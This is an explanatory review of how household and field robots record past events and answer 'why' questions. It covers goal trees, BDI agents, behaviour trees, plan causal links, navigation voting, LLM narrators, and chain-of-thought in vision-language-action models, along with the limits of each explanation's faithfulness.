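The layers of summaries may be part of the problem. The researchers also tested a version with a plain list of goals, no summaries above them and no forgetting. In simulated histories of 25 episodes, it answered 71 per cent of questions fully correctly, compared with 17 per cent for H²-EMV, but it used 37,000 tokens per question instead of about 10,000. This advantage may not last as the history grows. In earlier tests of H-EMV, which used different questions and 100 episodes, the version without higher summaries got 21 per cent right using 249,000 tokens, while the full tree got 25 per cent right using 5,600.

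Research on robots in changing homes also supports keeping original records. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) cites a finding that language models add more and more errors as they repeatedly rewrite their own memories, and that keeping the raw episodes works about as well as any method of summarising them. In the paper's own experiments, access to past sightings helped a robot search for objects in a home where the resident's routine changed during illness. H²-EMV also revises its summaries as events arrive, so a mistake in one could carry over into the next.

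### The question nobody has asked before

H²-EMV learns what to keep from the questions people have already asked, but after an accident an operator may need to ask something new. For example, an owner who often loses her keys might teach her robot to remember every place it sees them. If a guest later falls ill, she might ask how long the chicken sat on the counter before the robot put it in the fridge. The robot may still have a summary saying that it put the shopping away, but it has deleted the times because no rule told it to keep them. She can tell it to remember such things in future, but it can't recover the times it has already deleted.

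The robot in *Worth Remembering* (Gorlo, Wise and colleagues, 2026) instead stores moments that are surprising when they happen. A vision model turns each short stretch of video into 1,024 numbers. The system measures how many standard deviations each number is from its average over the previous 64 readings, then averages the results into a surprise score. When the score peaks above a threshold based on its typical value and spread, the robot stores a few frames with the time and place.

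Gorlo and colleagues added these moments to an existing memory that maps objects and places over time. They tested it on seven recordings from a robot travelling outdoors and through buildings. The system stored 1.7 per cent of the frames, and the proportion of correct answers rose from 71.1 to 79.6 per cent. Storing the same number of moments at regular intervals or at random gave 76.1 per cent. Choosing moments by surprise therefore accounted for less than half of the improvement, and the rest came from simply having extra images. The difference was clearer for questions about time, where the average error fell from 1.79 to 1.51 minutes with surprise but rose to more than 1.9 with either of the other methods. The model had to read 13 per cent more tokens.

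The system cannot get used to things, so something that keeps reappearing can trigger storage every time. It could also miss a problem that involves no sudden change. Chicken sitting on a counter for four hours would probably not cause a peak, although the map of objects might still show where it was.

*Learning to Live* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot's Yuanzheng Research Team, describes another approach. A small model checks the robot's video for new events, normally once a second. When it finds one, the system saves the images with a written record of the people, places and objects in them. If someone later asks about a detail missing from the written record, a program can go back to the images and add it. For example, a picture saved when a visitor walked into the kitchen might show the chicken in the background, even though nobody thought it mattered at the time.

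The team reports that, with the same number of records, this kept more useful evidence than saving images at regular intervals. They tested the complete system only on a replay of 24 hours of video from one real robot. The method still depends on the robot saving an image at the right moment. Even a complete set of images could only show the owner that the chicken was on the counter from two o'clock until six. To find out why the robot left it there, she would need a record of what the robot was trying to do.

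## How does a robot with explicit goals answer "why"?

If a robot stores its goals explicitly and uses them to choose its actions, it can tell its owner why it left the chicken on the counter by looking up what it was trying to do at two o'clock. Researchers have built such lookups in several ways, most of which move up or down a goal tree, as SHRDLU did to explain its actions with blocks.

### A goal tree for the candles

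Suppose Moravec's household robot works through this tree in the evening:

- Make dinner pleasant for the owner
  - Cook the meal
  - Light the table
    - Option 1: use candles (if the owner likes candlelight and there are candles in the drawer)
      - Go to the drawer
      - Pick up the candles
      - Put the candles on the table
    - Option 2: use the lamp (if the lamp works)
      - Switch on the lamp

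The robot has to cook the meal and light the table, but it needs only one way of lighting the table. It can take an option only if it believes that option's *preconditions*, shown in brackets, are true. As it works, it records which option it took and what it believed at the time.

The robot answers "why?" by moving up the tree. If the owner asks why it went to the drawer, it says it was getting candles to light the table. If she asks why again, it says it wanted to make dinner pleasant for her. It answers "how?" by moving down the tree, so if she asks how it lit the table, it lists the three steps with the candles. It can also explain why it took one branch by citing a belief ("I used candles because I believed you like candlelight") and why it didn't take another by citing a failed precondition ("I didn't use the lamp because I believed it was broken").

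As a procedure, this looks as follows:

1. Find the action or goal in the record. If it isn't there, reply that there is no record of it.
2. For "why?", give the goal directly above it. If there is none, say who set the goal.
3. For "how?", list the steps below it that the robot carried out. If there are none, reply that it is a basic action.
4. For "why this option?", give the preconditions that the robot believed were true when it chose.
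5. For "why not that option?", look for the alternative under the same goal. If it isn't there, reply that the robot had no such option. If the robot believed that a precondition was false, give that precondition. If it believed they were all true, give the rule that ranked the two options.

As with questions about confidence, the robot has to answer using the information it had when it made the decision, because someone may have repaired the lamp since then.

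The end of step 5 causes the most trouble. If the lamp works and there are candles in the drawer, the preconditions allow both options. The belief that the owner likes candlelight permits the robot to use candles but doesn't rank them above the lamp.

### Citing beliefs, goals and preferences

Many robots that can explain themselves this way are *BDI agents*, programs that choose actions from explicitly stored beliefs, desires and intentions. Desires are the agent's goals, and intentions are the plans it has adopted to achieve them. The agent has a library of plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. When the robot gets the goal of lighting the table, it looks for a plan triggered by that goal, checks the plan's condition against its beliefs, and adopts the plan if the condition holds.

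The survey *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes how an agent with explicit goals can explain its actions. The agent keeps a log of its past mental states and actions, and an algorithm selects which beliefs and goals to mention. Often either a belief or a goal can explain the same action. A boy may have opened a window because he believed someone was outside, or because he wanted to see who it was. Both explanations can be true, but an operator who suspects that a robot has a faulty sensor will learn more from the belief behind its action.

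Neither kind explains a preference between two available options. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues therefore add "valuings", which represent what the agent values in an outcome. In their example, each option in the goal tree has ratings for coffee quality, cost and distance. Suppose an agent could fetch free but bad coffee from down the corridor, or very good coffee from an expensive shop. If it brings the bad coffee and someone asks why, it could answer "because you wanted coffee", but that would explain either choice. A better answer is that the agent ranks low cost above quality.

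The candle robot could rate its options for atmosphere and safety. If it said it chose candles because it ranks atmosphere above safety, an owner with small children would know which setting to change. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko surveyed people's opinions of such explanations and found that people were particularly likely to prefer those that included valuings, such as this ranking. They also found evidence that explanations giving only one factor are too short.

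### Following the record backwards

To explain its past actions, a robot needs a record of what it did as well as the tree in its program, which shows only what it could have done. In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues adapted a tool for debugging BDI programs so that ordinary users could question a robot. The tool records a *trace*, a sequence of events such as gaining a belief, checking a plan's condition, selecting a plan and performing an action. Storing these events takes less work than saving the agent's full state at every step, and the tool can use them to reconstruct that state at any point.

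The tool answers a question by connecting each event to an earlier one. The robot performed an action because it had selected a plan that contained that action. It selected the plan because something triggered the plan and the robot believed that the plan's condition was true. The trigger came from an earlier plan, the robot's sensors or the start of the program. For the candles, the chain would run from putting them on the table back to selecting the candle plan, to the goal of lighting the table, to the dinner plan that set this goal, and to a goal that was there when the program started.

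A robot may switch between several plans, such as cooking and lighting candles on the table. Koeman and colleagues number the robot's intentions so that the tool doesn't explain lighting a candle with a reason that belongs to the cooking. The user first gets only the immediate reason and can click on parts of it to ask for more. In one example, a robot explains why it lifted some rubble, and the user can then ask why it believed it was at position (5, 5). A dictionary written for each application translates the program's symbols into English.

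Koeman and colleagues showed their tool's explanations to the developers of a program that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig. The developers thought their expert users would find the explanations useful, but no users tested them. The tool also couldn't answer "why not?" questions. *Ex-Plan*, by Davies and Esfandiari, presents a method for similar agents that answers questions of the form "Why did the agent do X rather than Y?" It reconstructs the decision by combining the plans' triggers and conditions with the trace.

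### Behaviour trees and failed steps

Other robots run on *behaviour trees*, which programmers use to organise actions and decide what happens when one fails. A sequence node runs the nodes below it in order and fails if any of them fails. A fallback node tries the nodes below it in order until one succeeds. A decorator node modifies a single node below it, for instance by retrying it. The nodes at the bottom carry out actions or check conditions.

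Many nodes in a behavior tree are not goals, even though the tree resembles a goal tree. A robot that moved up one level from an action to answer "why?" might find only an instruction to retry it. *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees* (Han, Giger and colleagues, 2021) therefore recasts the tree as a goal, subgoals, steps and actions. It leaves out decorators, such as the retry instruction, and any control node that has the same name as a node directly below it. To answer "why?", the program climbs to the first ancestor with a different name, and to answer "how?", it searches downwards for the first named steps.

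They applied this to a robot that collects parts for a gearbox and inserts a large gear into a machine. If someone asks why it is scanning its surroundings, it answers, "I scan scene for collision avoidance in order to insert large gear." To explain a failure, the program looks for a fallback node that had to try an alternative, or a retry node that has started another attempt, and then finds the action or check that failed. The robot might say, "I could not detect chuck because lift torso failed," where the chuck is the part of the machine that holds the gear. An operator would then know to look at the robot's torso instead of its camera.

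The program starts from whichever node is running when someone asks. To answer the same questions later, the robot would also have to log when each node ran and whether it succeeded. The answers also depend on how programmers named the nodes. In a second example, a simulated taxi says "I drop off passenger in order to go drop off passenger" because two nodes have different names that mean the same thing. Han and colleagues did not test the explanations with users.

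In *Generating Explanations of Action Failures in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, Thielstrom, Roque and colleagues tested how people use explanations of failure. Before acting, their robot checks that it knows how to perform the action, that the person has the authority to order it, and that the preconditions hold. It can fail at any of these checks, or later while carrying out the action. The program then builds a sentence from the goal, the failed action and the reason for the failure.

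In one study, 100 people each watched four videos of a robot that had failed to "prepare the product" and were asked what would allow it to finish. Participants who heard only explanations like "I cannot prepare the product because I cannot weigh the product" chose the right remedy less often than those who also heard why, for instance that the scale was occupied. Once the explanation included the reason, adding the links between goal, action and reason made no significant difference. Knowing which precondition failed may therefore help someone fix a problem more than knowing the goals above it.

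### How can a plan's steps explain each other?

Some robots use a *planner*, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that will achieve a goal. The plan may be a flat list of actions rather than a tree of goals. In *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments*, Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues added a separate program that describes the steps of an underwater robot's plan in words and reports failures and changes of plan. To say why a step is in the plan, a robot also needs to know how the steps are connected.

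A common method uses *causal links*. An action A has a causal link to a later action B if an effect of A is a precondition of B, and no action in between undoes that effect. For example, if opening the drawer makes the candles reachable, and the robot has to reach them to pick them up, it can say that it opened the drawer to pick up the candles.

Lindner and Olz's *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links* shows how explaining an action by its causal links can misstate a robot's purpose. Suppose someone asks a robot for a coke and also wants one always kept in the fridge, which has room for only one. The robot serves the coke and then refills the fridge. Refilling requires an empty fridge, and serving the coke empties it, so a causal link connects the two actions. Putting this link into words in the usual way, the robot says that it served the coke in order to refill the fridge.

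Lindner and Olz separate facts that make an action possible from facts that make it necessary. To test for necessity, their program sets a fact to false just before the action and checks whether the robot could then have reached its goal without that action, using only some or all of the actions planned after it. If so, the fact made the action necessary. For example, suppose a robot serves a coke and then refills the fridge. If there had still been a coke in the fridge after serving, the robot could have stopped there. It can therefore explain that it had to refill the fridge because serving the coke left the fridge empty.

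The test also finds reasons that causal links miss. For example, a robot may apologise after passing too close to someone. It can apologise at any time, so no precondition links the apology to what happened. But if the robot hadn't passed too close, it wouldn't have needed to apologise.

The links can also be ambiguous. If a robot has goals to serve coffee, serve water and serve a drink, both the coffee and the water satisfy the third goal, and the links don't show which one the robot meant as the drink. Skipping steps can produce nonsense, such as the claim that serving coke results in coke being in the fridge. The test can also become slow, because the computation may grow exponentially with the length of the plan. It took 120 milliseconds for a three-step plan in which a TIAGo robot asked someone to open a laboratory door, went through and asked them to close it.

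The robot in the coke example gives the wrong purpose even though every action, effect and precondition in its plan is correct. Some planners identify causal links during the search, but for others a separate program has to add the links afterwards. An explanation based on links added afterwards shows how the steps fit together, which may differ from why the planner chose them.

### Turning votes into a reason

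A robot may also act for several reasons at once, some of which conflict. *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that explains the choices of SemaFORR, a navigation system that picks one movement at a time. SemaFORR first applies a few strict rules, such as heading for a target in plain view and not hitting walls. If several possible movements remain, rules of thumb called Advisors each score them from 0 to 10, and SemaFORR picks the movement with the highest total.

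The following example from Korpan and colleagues has four Advisors and four possible movements. Movement 4 is a long move forward.

| Advisor's aim | Movement 1 | Movement 2 | Movement 3 | Movement 4 | Support for movement 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.49 |
| Stay away from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Use well-travelled spots | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | −0.34 |
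| Go somewhere unfamiliar | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.78 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 | |

Movement 4 wins. To find out which Advisors favoured it most strongly, WHY calculates:

support = (score for the movement − Advisor's average score) / standard deviation of the Advisor's scores

The Advisor for getting close to the target gave scores with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of about 4.69, so its support is (10 − 3) / 4.69 = 1.49. WHY leaves out Advisors whose support is between −0.75 and 0.75. It translates support between 0.75 and 1.5 as "want", and anything higher as "really want". Support below −0.75 becomes "don't want" or "really don't want". In this example, the robot says that it decided to move forward a lot because it wants to get close to the target, although it doesn't want to go somewhere it has already been.

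This explanation leaves out an Advisor that affected the result. The Advisor for staying away from obstacles gave movement 4 a 10 and movement 3 a 9. Without those scores, both movements would have had a total of 12, and SemaFORR breaks ties at random. The explanation gives the strongest preference correctly, but an operator couldn't tell from it that avoiding obstacles decided the choice between the two movements.

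If someone asks how sure the robot is, WHY first measures how much the Advisors disagree. It divides the total for the chosen movement by the highest possible total, which gives p = 22 / 40 = 0.55, and then calculates:

disagreement = 2 × p × (1 − p) = 0.495

It also measures how far the winning total is above the average for all four movements, again in standard deviations, which gives 0.66. It combines the two:

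confidence = (0.5 − disagreement) × 0.66 ≈ 0.003

If the value is 0.0375 or lower, the robot says it isn't sure because its reasons conflict. But it would also report a conflict if every Advisor gave a movement a 5, because the measure would put disagreement at its maximum of 0.5 even though the Advisors agreed perfectly.

WHY answers "why not?" questions by comparing two movements. If someone asks about movement 2, the robot says it considered that movement because it would let them go somewhere new, but felt slightly more strongly about movement 4 because it brings them closer to the target.

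Korpan and colleagues ran WHY in a simulated office building while a robot travelled to 230 destinations. WHY explained 107,902 decisions, taking less than three milliseconds each on average. It described the robot as "really" sure in 2.4 per cent of the decisions that the Advisors settled, "only somewhat" sure in 42.6 per cent, and not sure in the other 54.9 per cent. The researchers did not report whether the decisions the robot was sure about turned out better. They chose the cut-offs for phrases such as "really want" by looking through thousands of decisions, and had not yet tested the explanations with people.

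### When should a home robot explain itself, and what should it say?

The methods described so far could produce more explanation than people want. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* studies when people want an explanation from a home robot and what they want it to contain. In one example, a user asks a robot to put the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is near the table but first goes to the dishwasher and opens it.

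The researchers surveyed 33 students and staff from academic institutions, most of them aged 25 to 34. Participants saw a picture of a robot in a kitchen and read at least three of six descriptions of a household task in which the robot did something unexpected. For each description, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated how useful six explanations were.

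People were more likely to want an explanation when they were more surprised. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds by 3.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62), which would raise an even chance of wanting an explanation to about 77 per cent. The 120 responses came from only 33 people, so they were not independent. The result fits the suggestion that participants in the Wachowiak study might have rated why-questions higher if the robots had surprised them more.

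The table shows the average usefulness of each kind of explanation. The examples are invented to fit the dishwasher story.

| What the explanation contains | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The circumstances that mattered | "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going to open it." | 4.38 |
| The same, plus an unnecessary action | "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going to open it, and then I will go to the table." | 4.06 |
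| Many current beliefs | "The dishwasher is closed, one cup is used, another is clean, and I am holding nothing." | 3.88 |
| Many current intentions | "I intend to open the dishwasher, go to the table, pick up the cup and put it away." | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | "I am putting away the used cups." | 1.59 |
| The action | "I am going to the dishwasher." | 1.53 |

A robot that answered "why?" by naming the top goal in its goal tree would therefore have given one of the least useful answers. But the participants had already read what the task was, so the goal told them little. An owner who comes home to find the dishwasher open may not know that the robot was putting cups away, and could find the goal more useful.

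These results led to two algorithms, one of which decides when to explain an action. For every action, the robot keeps a list of actions that the user expects to come next. If the next action in its plan isn't on that list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list. If the lists start out empty, the robot explains each new pair of consecutive actions once. It can keep separate lists for different users, which gives it a simple model of what each person expects.

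The published procedure compares only neighbouring actions within the same plan. In the dishwasher example, going to the dishwasher is the first action in a smaller plan for opening it, so the procedure would miss the action that surprised the user. To catch it, the robot would have to compare that action with the last one it performed before the smaller plan began.

The other algorithm decides what to say:

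1. Collect the conditions of the current plan and all the plans above it.
2. Starting with the surprising action, go through the remaining steps of the current plan until one changes any of those conditions.
3. Give the conditions and the actions up to that step.

The plan for putting a cup away applies if the cup is used. The smaller plan for opening the dishwasher applies if the door is closed and the robot isn't holding anything. Going to the dishwasher changes none of these conditions, but opening the door changes one. The explanation therefore contains all three conditions and both actions. In English, the robot might say, "I am going to the dishwasher to open it, because the cup is used, the door is closed and my hand is empty." The paper's formal definition leaves out the conditions of the current plan, but its worked example includes them. Without them, the robot wouldn't mention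 the closed door.

The researchers tried both algorithms on a simulated household robot but not on a physical one, and they did not ask people to rate the explanations. The robot gives its explanation before it acts, so it would have to save the explanation for an owner who asks later.

### Are these accounts faithful by construction?

Thielstrom and colleagues describe their robot's explanations as "an accurate representation of the robot's operation", unlike after-the-fact interpretations of a black box. This claim is reasonable when the robot chooses between options that it represents. If the candle robot says it used candles because it believed the owner likes candlelight, its answer comes from the same stored belief that its program checked when it chose. An engineer can test the answer by removing that belief, running the decision again and seeing whether the robot turns on the lamp.

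The claim is weaker when the robot's sensor data is wrong. Sensor noise can make the gearbox robot confuse two parts of similar height, and Han and colleagues note that it may not detect that it has picked up the wrong one. If an operator asks why it took that part, it will give its reason for taking the part it meant to pick up. The answer is faithful, since the mistaken belief guided the arm, but it doesn't reveal the mistake. Asking why the robot held that belief may not reveal it either. In Koeman and colleagues' system, the chain of reasons for a belief that came from the sensors ends with what the robot perceived, so the system can't explain how the camera input led to a false belief.

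A robot's explanation can also leave out priorities that a programmer wrote by hand. When several plans fit, Koeman and colleagues' robot by default selects the one that comes first in the program. Its explanation gives the condition that the selected plan met, but not that another plan also fit. If the lamp plan had come before the candle plan, the robot might have used the lamp with the same beliefs and goals. Similarly, the dishwasher robot stores the order of its steps but not the reason for it. Its plan lists opening the dishwasher before fetching the cup, perhaps because the programmer didn't want it to open the door with a cup in its hand.

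The goal tree can't explain the snapped candle either, because it contains nothing about how hard the robot grips. Thielstrom and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. When one of their robot's basic actions fails partway through, the robot has no information about the failure except that the expected result didn't occur.

An explanation can also come from a behaviour tree built after the robot learned its behaviour. Han and colleagues trained the simulated taxi to maximise a reward, with a large bonus for delivering the passenger and a penalty for tolls. They then turned its best route into a tree, partly automatically, with names for the goal and subgoals. When asked why it is moving right, the taxi answers that it is doing so to reach the passenger, but training gave it a rule for which action to take in each position, with no subgoal of that name. The taxi also takes three extra steps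 to avoid a toll, and the tree doesn't mention tolls. Han and colleagues' method can show a person where this route differs from the one they expected, but the person would have to look at the rewards to find out why.

Korpan and colleagues suggest running WHY alongside other navigation systems, where it could also give unfaithful reasons. If another system chose a movement, WHY could explain it with any Advisors that supported it, even though they had no part in the choice. The robot would word this plausible reason as confidently as a faithful one. *AgentSpeaX* similarly criticizes some explanation methods for BDI agents for relying on extra machinery that runs alongside the agent instead of working directly from its execution. An operator who wants to know whether a robot's reasons are faithful should therefore ask its builders whether it explains an action with the same goals and beliefs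 it used to choose that action.

### Where the chain of "why" stops

Even when every answer is faithful, the robot eventually has no further reason to give. In Koeman and colleagues' system, explanations stop at the goals and beliefs the program started with. In Han and colleagues' system, they stop at the overall goal, which is just the name at the top of the tree. Similarly, the coffee agent can say that it ranks low cost above quality, but if a programmer chose that ranking, the agent has no reason of its own for it.

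The candle robot's chain of reasons ends with the goal of making dinner pleasant for its owner. If she asked for a pleasant dinner, the robot can truthfully say that it was following her request. If the goal came with the robot, it can say that its designers gave it the goal. If it added that it wants her to be happy, it would be making up a motive, unless it also stores her happiness as a goal and uses that goal to choose what to do. The designers may have had their own reasons, such as selling more robots, but unless someone told the robot those reasons, the owner would have to ask the company that made it.

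## Where do the reasons come from when the behaviour was learned?

If a robot learned its behaviour, it may be able to answer only one "why?" before it runs out of reasons.

OpenVLA is a *vision-language-action model*, a learned policy that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. At each step, the model converts an image and an instruction, such as "put a carrot on a plate", into tokens. A neural network with about seven billion adjustable numbers turns these into seven more tokens, each of which selects one of 256 values for one dimension of the next small movement. The robot moves, takes a new image and repeats the process.

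An engineer could log all of this, including every number inside the network, and still find no entry for a subgoal, a precondition or a rejected alternative. OpenVLA receives the instruction in words, so a robot running it could truthfully say, as SHRDLU did, that it acted "because you asked me to". But the robot has no stored reason for reaching around the left side of the bowl instead of the right.

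An explanation of learned behaviour can instead come from a rule fitted to the robot's past behaviour, a human expert, a narrator that reads the records afterwards, or text that the policy generates before the robot moves.

### Fitting a rule to past behaviour

A program can study a robot's behaviour from outside by going through its log. It notes which conditions held each time the robot took an action and looks for the rule that best predicts that action. The robot then uses the rule to answer questions.

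Suppose the robot that learned to fetch candles has laid the table 100 times:

| Tablecloth | Meal | Times | Fetched candles |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Dinner | 60 | 58 |
| White | Breakfast | 5 | 5 |
| None | Dinner | 10 | 1 |
| None | Breakfast | 25 | 0 |

The rule "fetch candles if there is a white tablecloth" predicts correctly 97 times out of 100, compared with 84 for "fetch candles at dinner", so the program picks the tablecloth rule. The robot can now tell its owner something she would probably never have guessed. If she asks why there were no candles last night, the program compares last night's conditions with the rule and replies that the table was bare.

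The result depends on which conditions someone thought to include in the log. Without a column for tablecloths, the program would give dinner as the reason, and the owner would hear a sensible explanation that fits 84 per cent of cases but names the wrong cause. The log also has to cover the right variety of situations. With only the first and last rows, both rules would be right in 83 of 85 cases, and the program could not distinguish between them.

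A rule of this kind describes what the robot usually does, so it can fail to explain the one occasion an operator cares about. At one dinner, the robot fetched candles for a bare table. Perhaps a white napkin was lying on it, but an operator couldn't tell that from the rule.

The rule played no part in any of the 100 decisions. Its only connection to them is how well it predicts the robot's behaviour. An engineer can test this by putting a white cloth on the table at breakfast and seeing what the robot does. The same is true of the behaviour tree that Han and colleagues built for their trained taxi.

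### Borrowing an expert's explanations

People who work with a robot often have their own ideas about why it behaves as it does. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explain Yourself*, used an expert's ideas to build MIRIAM, a chat program for questioning autonomous vehicles in places such as the deep sea. The expert watched videos of missions and explained aloud what the vehicle was doing and why. The researchers turned these explanations into a decision tree that links a vehicle's behaviour to possible reasons for it.

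When a user asks "why?", MIRIAM checks the tree against the current state and history of the mission and estimates a probability for each reason. It describes a probability above 80 per cent as high confidence, 40 to 80 per cent as medium and less than 40 per cent as low. In one example, when a user asks why the vehicle is spiralling up, MIRIAM replies that it could be getting a GPS fix or moving to a safe depth of five metres, both with medium confidence. When the user asks again later in the mission, MIRIAM gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence. It can also answer some "why not?" questions, such as explaining that the vehicle isn't taking a GPS fix because the rules don't allow one during its current transit.

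These confidence levels measure how well each explanation fits the mission data, but an operator could easily misread them as the vehicle's uncertainty about its own action. The vehicle's control software had presumably started either a GPS fix or a change of depth, and MIRIAM was inferring which.

The method doesn't depend on how the control software works. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues demonstrated it with Neptune, an autonomy program from SeeByte, and wrote that it could also describe complex neural networks, citing earlier work that used people's explanations to account for networks playing games. This independence makes the method easy to apply, but it also means nothing inside the vehicle keeps the explanations correct. If engineers retrained a vehicle and it began to surface for a new reason, MIRIAM would keep giving the old one until somebody changed the tree.

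The expert came from the same group as the operators, so the researchers predicted that the explanations would fit the way operators already think. They note that this wouldn't hold for home robots, whose users and designers think about them differently. But an operator may be slow to question a wrong explanation if it is familiar enough that she would have given it herself. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues left user tests for later, including a comparison between listing every possible reason and listing only those with high confidence in MIRIAM's model. Informal feedback suggested that phrases such as "it is likely" might make users trust the reports less.

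### Asking a narrator

A narrator such as the one in H-EMV reads the records again for each question, so nobody has to prepare a tree of answers. *Personalised Explainable Robots Using LLMs* (Gebellí, Hriscu and colleagues, 2025) lists other versions in which a language model receives the robot's behaviour tree, retrieved parts of its log, or information from a second model that interprets images.

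Their own narrator explains the actions of a robot that patrols the geriatric unit of a hospital. The robot alerts nurses when someone has fallen, when a vulnerable patient is standing alone, or when a door that should be open is closed. When a nurse asks a question, one language model summarises the log of the last five minutes, and another identifies the topic. The system looks up the rules that the developers wrote for that topic in ordinary language. It also summarises how much the nurse already knows, based on her earlier questions and her use of the robot's app. A final model writes the answer from all of this. The whole process takes four to five seconds.

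Gebellí and colleagues collected two months of the robot's logs, then simulated questions about alarms it had raised or missed. A first-time user got a long explanation of why the robot had not reported a standing patient. A regular user got a short answer about a closed door. A user who had dealt with four "robot blocked" alarms before a long holiday got a detailed answer that referred to the earlier discussions. The researchers presented these as examples and did not measure how often the explanations were correct. They also assumed that people ask about something that just happened, so a question at the end of a shift would need a different way of searching the log.

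Most of the reasons come from the developers' rules. Suppose the rules have the robot report a standing patient only if she is on a list of vulnerable people. If she wasn't on the list, the narrator can correctly explain why there was no alarm. But if she was on the list and the robot mistook her for a coat on a stand, the log would contain neither an alarm nor an error, and the narrator might still give one of the rules as the reason. The hospital robot is at least programmed to follow rules, whereas for a learned policy, the same kind of document would describe what the developers hoped training had produced.

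Video gives a narrator more information. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind use Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's latest models, to work out why a robot failed at a task from recordings. The model also helps them test improvements in simulation and on real robots. These tests are important because a recording shows everything in front of the camera but not which parts of it the policy responded to. A video of the candle robot would show the tablecloth, the owner and the dinner, and a narrator would have to pick one as the reason.

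### Writing before moving

Explanations from a fitted rule, an expert or a narrator come too late to affect the action. Zawalski and colleagues instead trained OpenVLA to write a *chain of thought* before each movement. A chain of thought is text that a model writes as its reasoning before it answers or acts.

The model restates the task and lists a plan. It then names the current subtask and a direction of movement, with a short reason for each. Finally, it writes down the positions of the gripper and the objects in the image before producing the seven tokens for the movement. When the task is to put a black bowl in a blue sink, for example, the plan is to move to the bowl, pick it up, move to the sink and let go. The text gives the direction as right because the bowl is to the robot's right. The model generates each token using the ones before it, so all of this text is available when it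 computes the movement.

The robot succeeded more often when it wrote out its reasoning before acting. In 314 trials per model with a real robot arm, the version that wrote its reasoning succeeded 66 per cent of the time with the camera in a familiar position, compared with 44 per cent for OpenVLA without written reasoning. With the camera in a new position, the figures were 64 and 30 per cent.

The text also helped people find and correct mistakes. In one trial, the robot failed to pick up a screwdriver, and its text showed that it had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver. In another test, a person could interrupt the robot once and correct it in ordinary language. ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to fit the correction, and the robot used the new text for the next five steps. The robot had succeeded in 32 per cent of these difficult trials without help, and the paper reports an improvement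 of 48 per cent with the correction. Two other models, which were given the corrections in their instructions, improved less.

This shows that the text can change what the robot does, but not that the text the robot wrote for itself caused any particular movement. Establishing that would require separate tests. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that the model could write one plan and follow another, although they found that the text and the movements often agreed closely.

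The policy learned to give reasons by imitating explanations that another model wrote, which is a further cause for caution. The training data began as 60,000 recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control, with no record of why they moved it as they did. The researchers used software to describe each scene, locate the objects and work out which way the arm was about to move. They then gave the instruction, the description and the movements to Gemini 1.0, an earlier Google model, which wrote a plan and a brief explanation for each step.

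If somebody trained the candle robot this way, the narrator might write "the owner would like candlelight" beside every recording in which a person fetched candles. Nearly all of these recordings would show a white tablecloth. The robot could then learn both to write the sentence and to fetch the candles when it sees the cloth, without the sentence affecting what its arm does.

A model can write such text even for a robot it isn't controlling. Zawalski and colleagues trained one version of their model on recordings from many robots, but with written reasoning for only one kind of arm. It could still produce plans and directions for pictures of other robots. On simulated images of one of these robots, it made more reasoning mistakes and performed no better than a policy that wrote nothing. Fluent text is therefore poor evidence that the text guides the robot's actions.

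An operator who asks at the end of the day can use the text only if the robot has saved it. The training also removed the model's ability to answer questions in conversation. The researchers could restore this ability by mixing ordinary question-and-answer data into the training, but an answer given in the evening would be new text written after the action, much like a narrator's account.

The saved text can also be slightly out of date. The robot generates about 350 tokens per step when it writes out its reasoning, compared with seven when it doesn't. To save time, it can reuse parts of the text, such as the plan, for five steps at a time. In a small comparison, this made it 24 per cent faster without lowering its success rate. But if the carrot rolled away during those steps, the text beside the next movement might still describe the old plan.

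### What Google claims for its robots' thoughts

In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) applied the same idea to larger robots, including Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo. The team's action model can write a "thinking trace" before the robot moves, and the team reports that this noticeably improves progress on multi-step tasks. The team also makes a bolder claim about transparency than Zawalski and colleagues did. It writes that people can read the traces to inspect what the robot plans to do and predict its next steps, which makes the robot safer and easier to trust. The team describes its evidence for this as qualitative.

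In the main example, Apollo packs objects into a white bag. Each trace gives the next step, such as picking up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand, and then describes the motion. When a water bottle slips out of the right hand and lands near the left, the next trace has the robot pick it up with its left hand.

Someone watching the robot could use this trace to predict what it was about to do. Someone who read the trace that evening would see that the robot switched hands, but would need the video to learn that the bottle had slipped. The published traces are good records of what a robot was trying to do, but they contain little about why it did it that way.

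It isn't clear that later robots will write out more of their reasoning. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the new system lets robots "reason through every movement", but her announcement describes the action model as turning vision and language into motor control and doesn't mention written traces from it. Thinking also takes time. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, said the robots moved slowly because they had to stop and think about what to do next, according to XYZ's *Google zaprezentował nowy model Gemini AI. Stworzony specjalnie dla robotów*.

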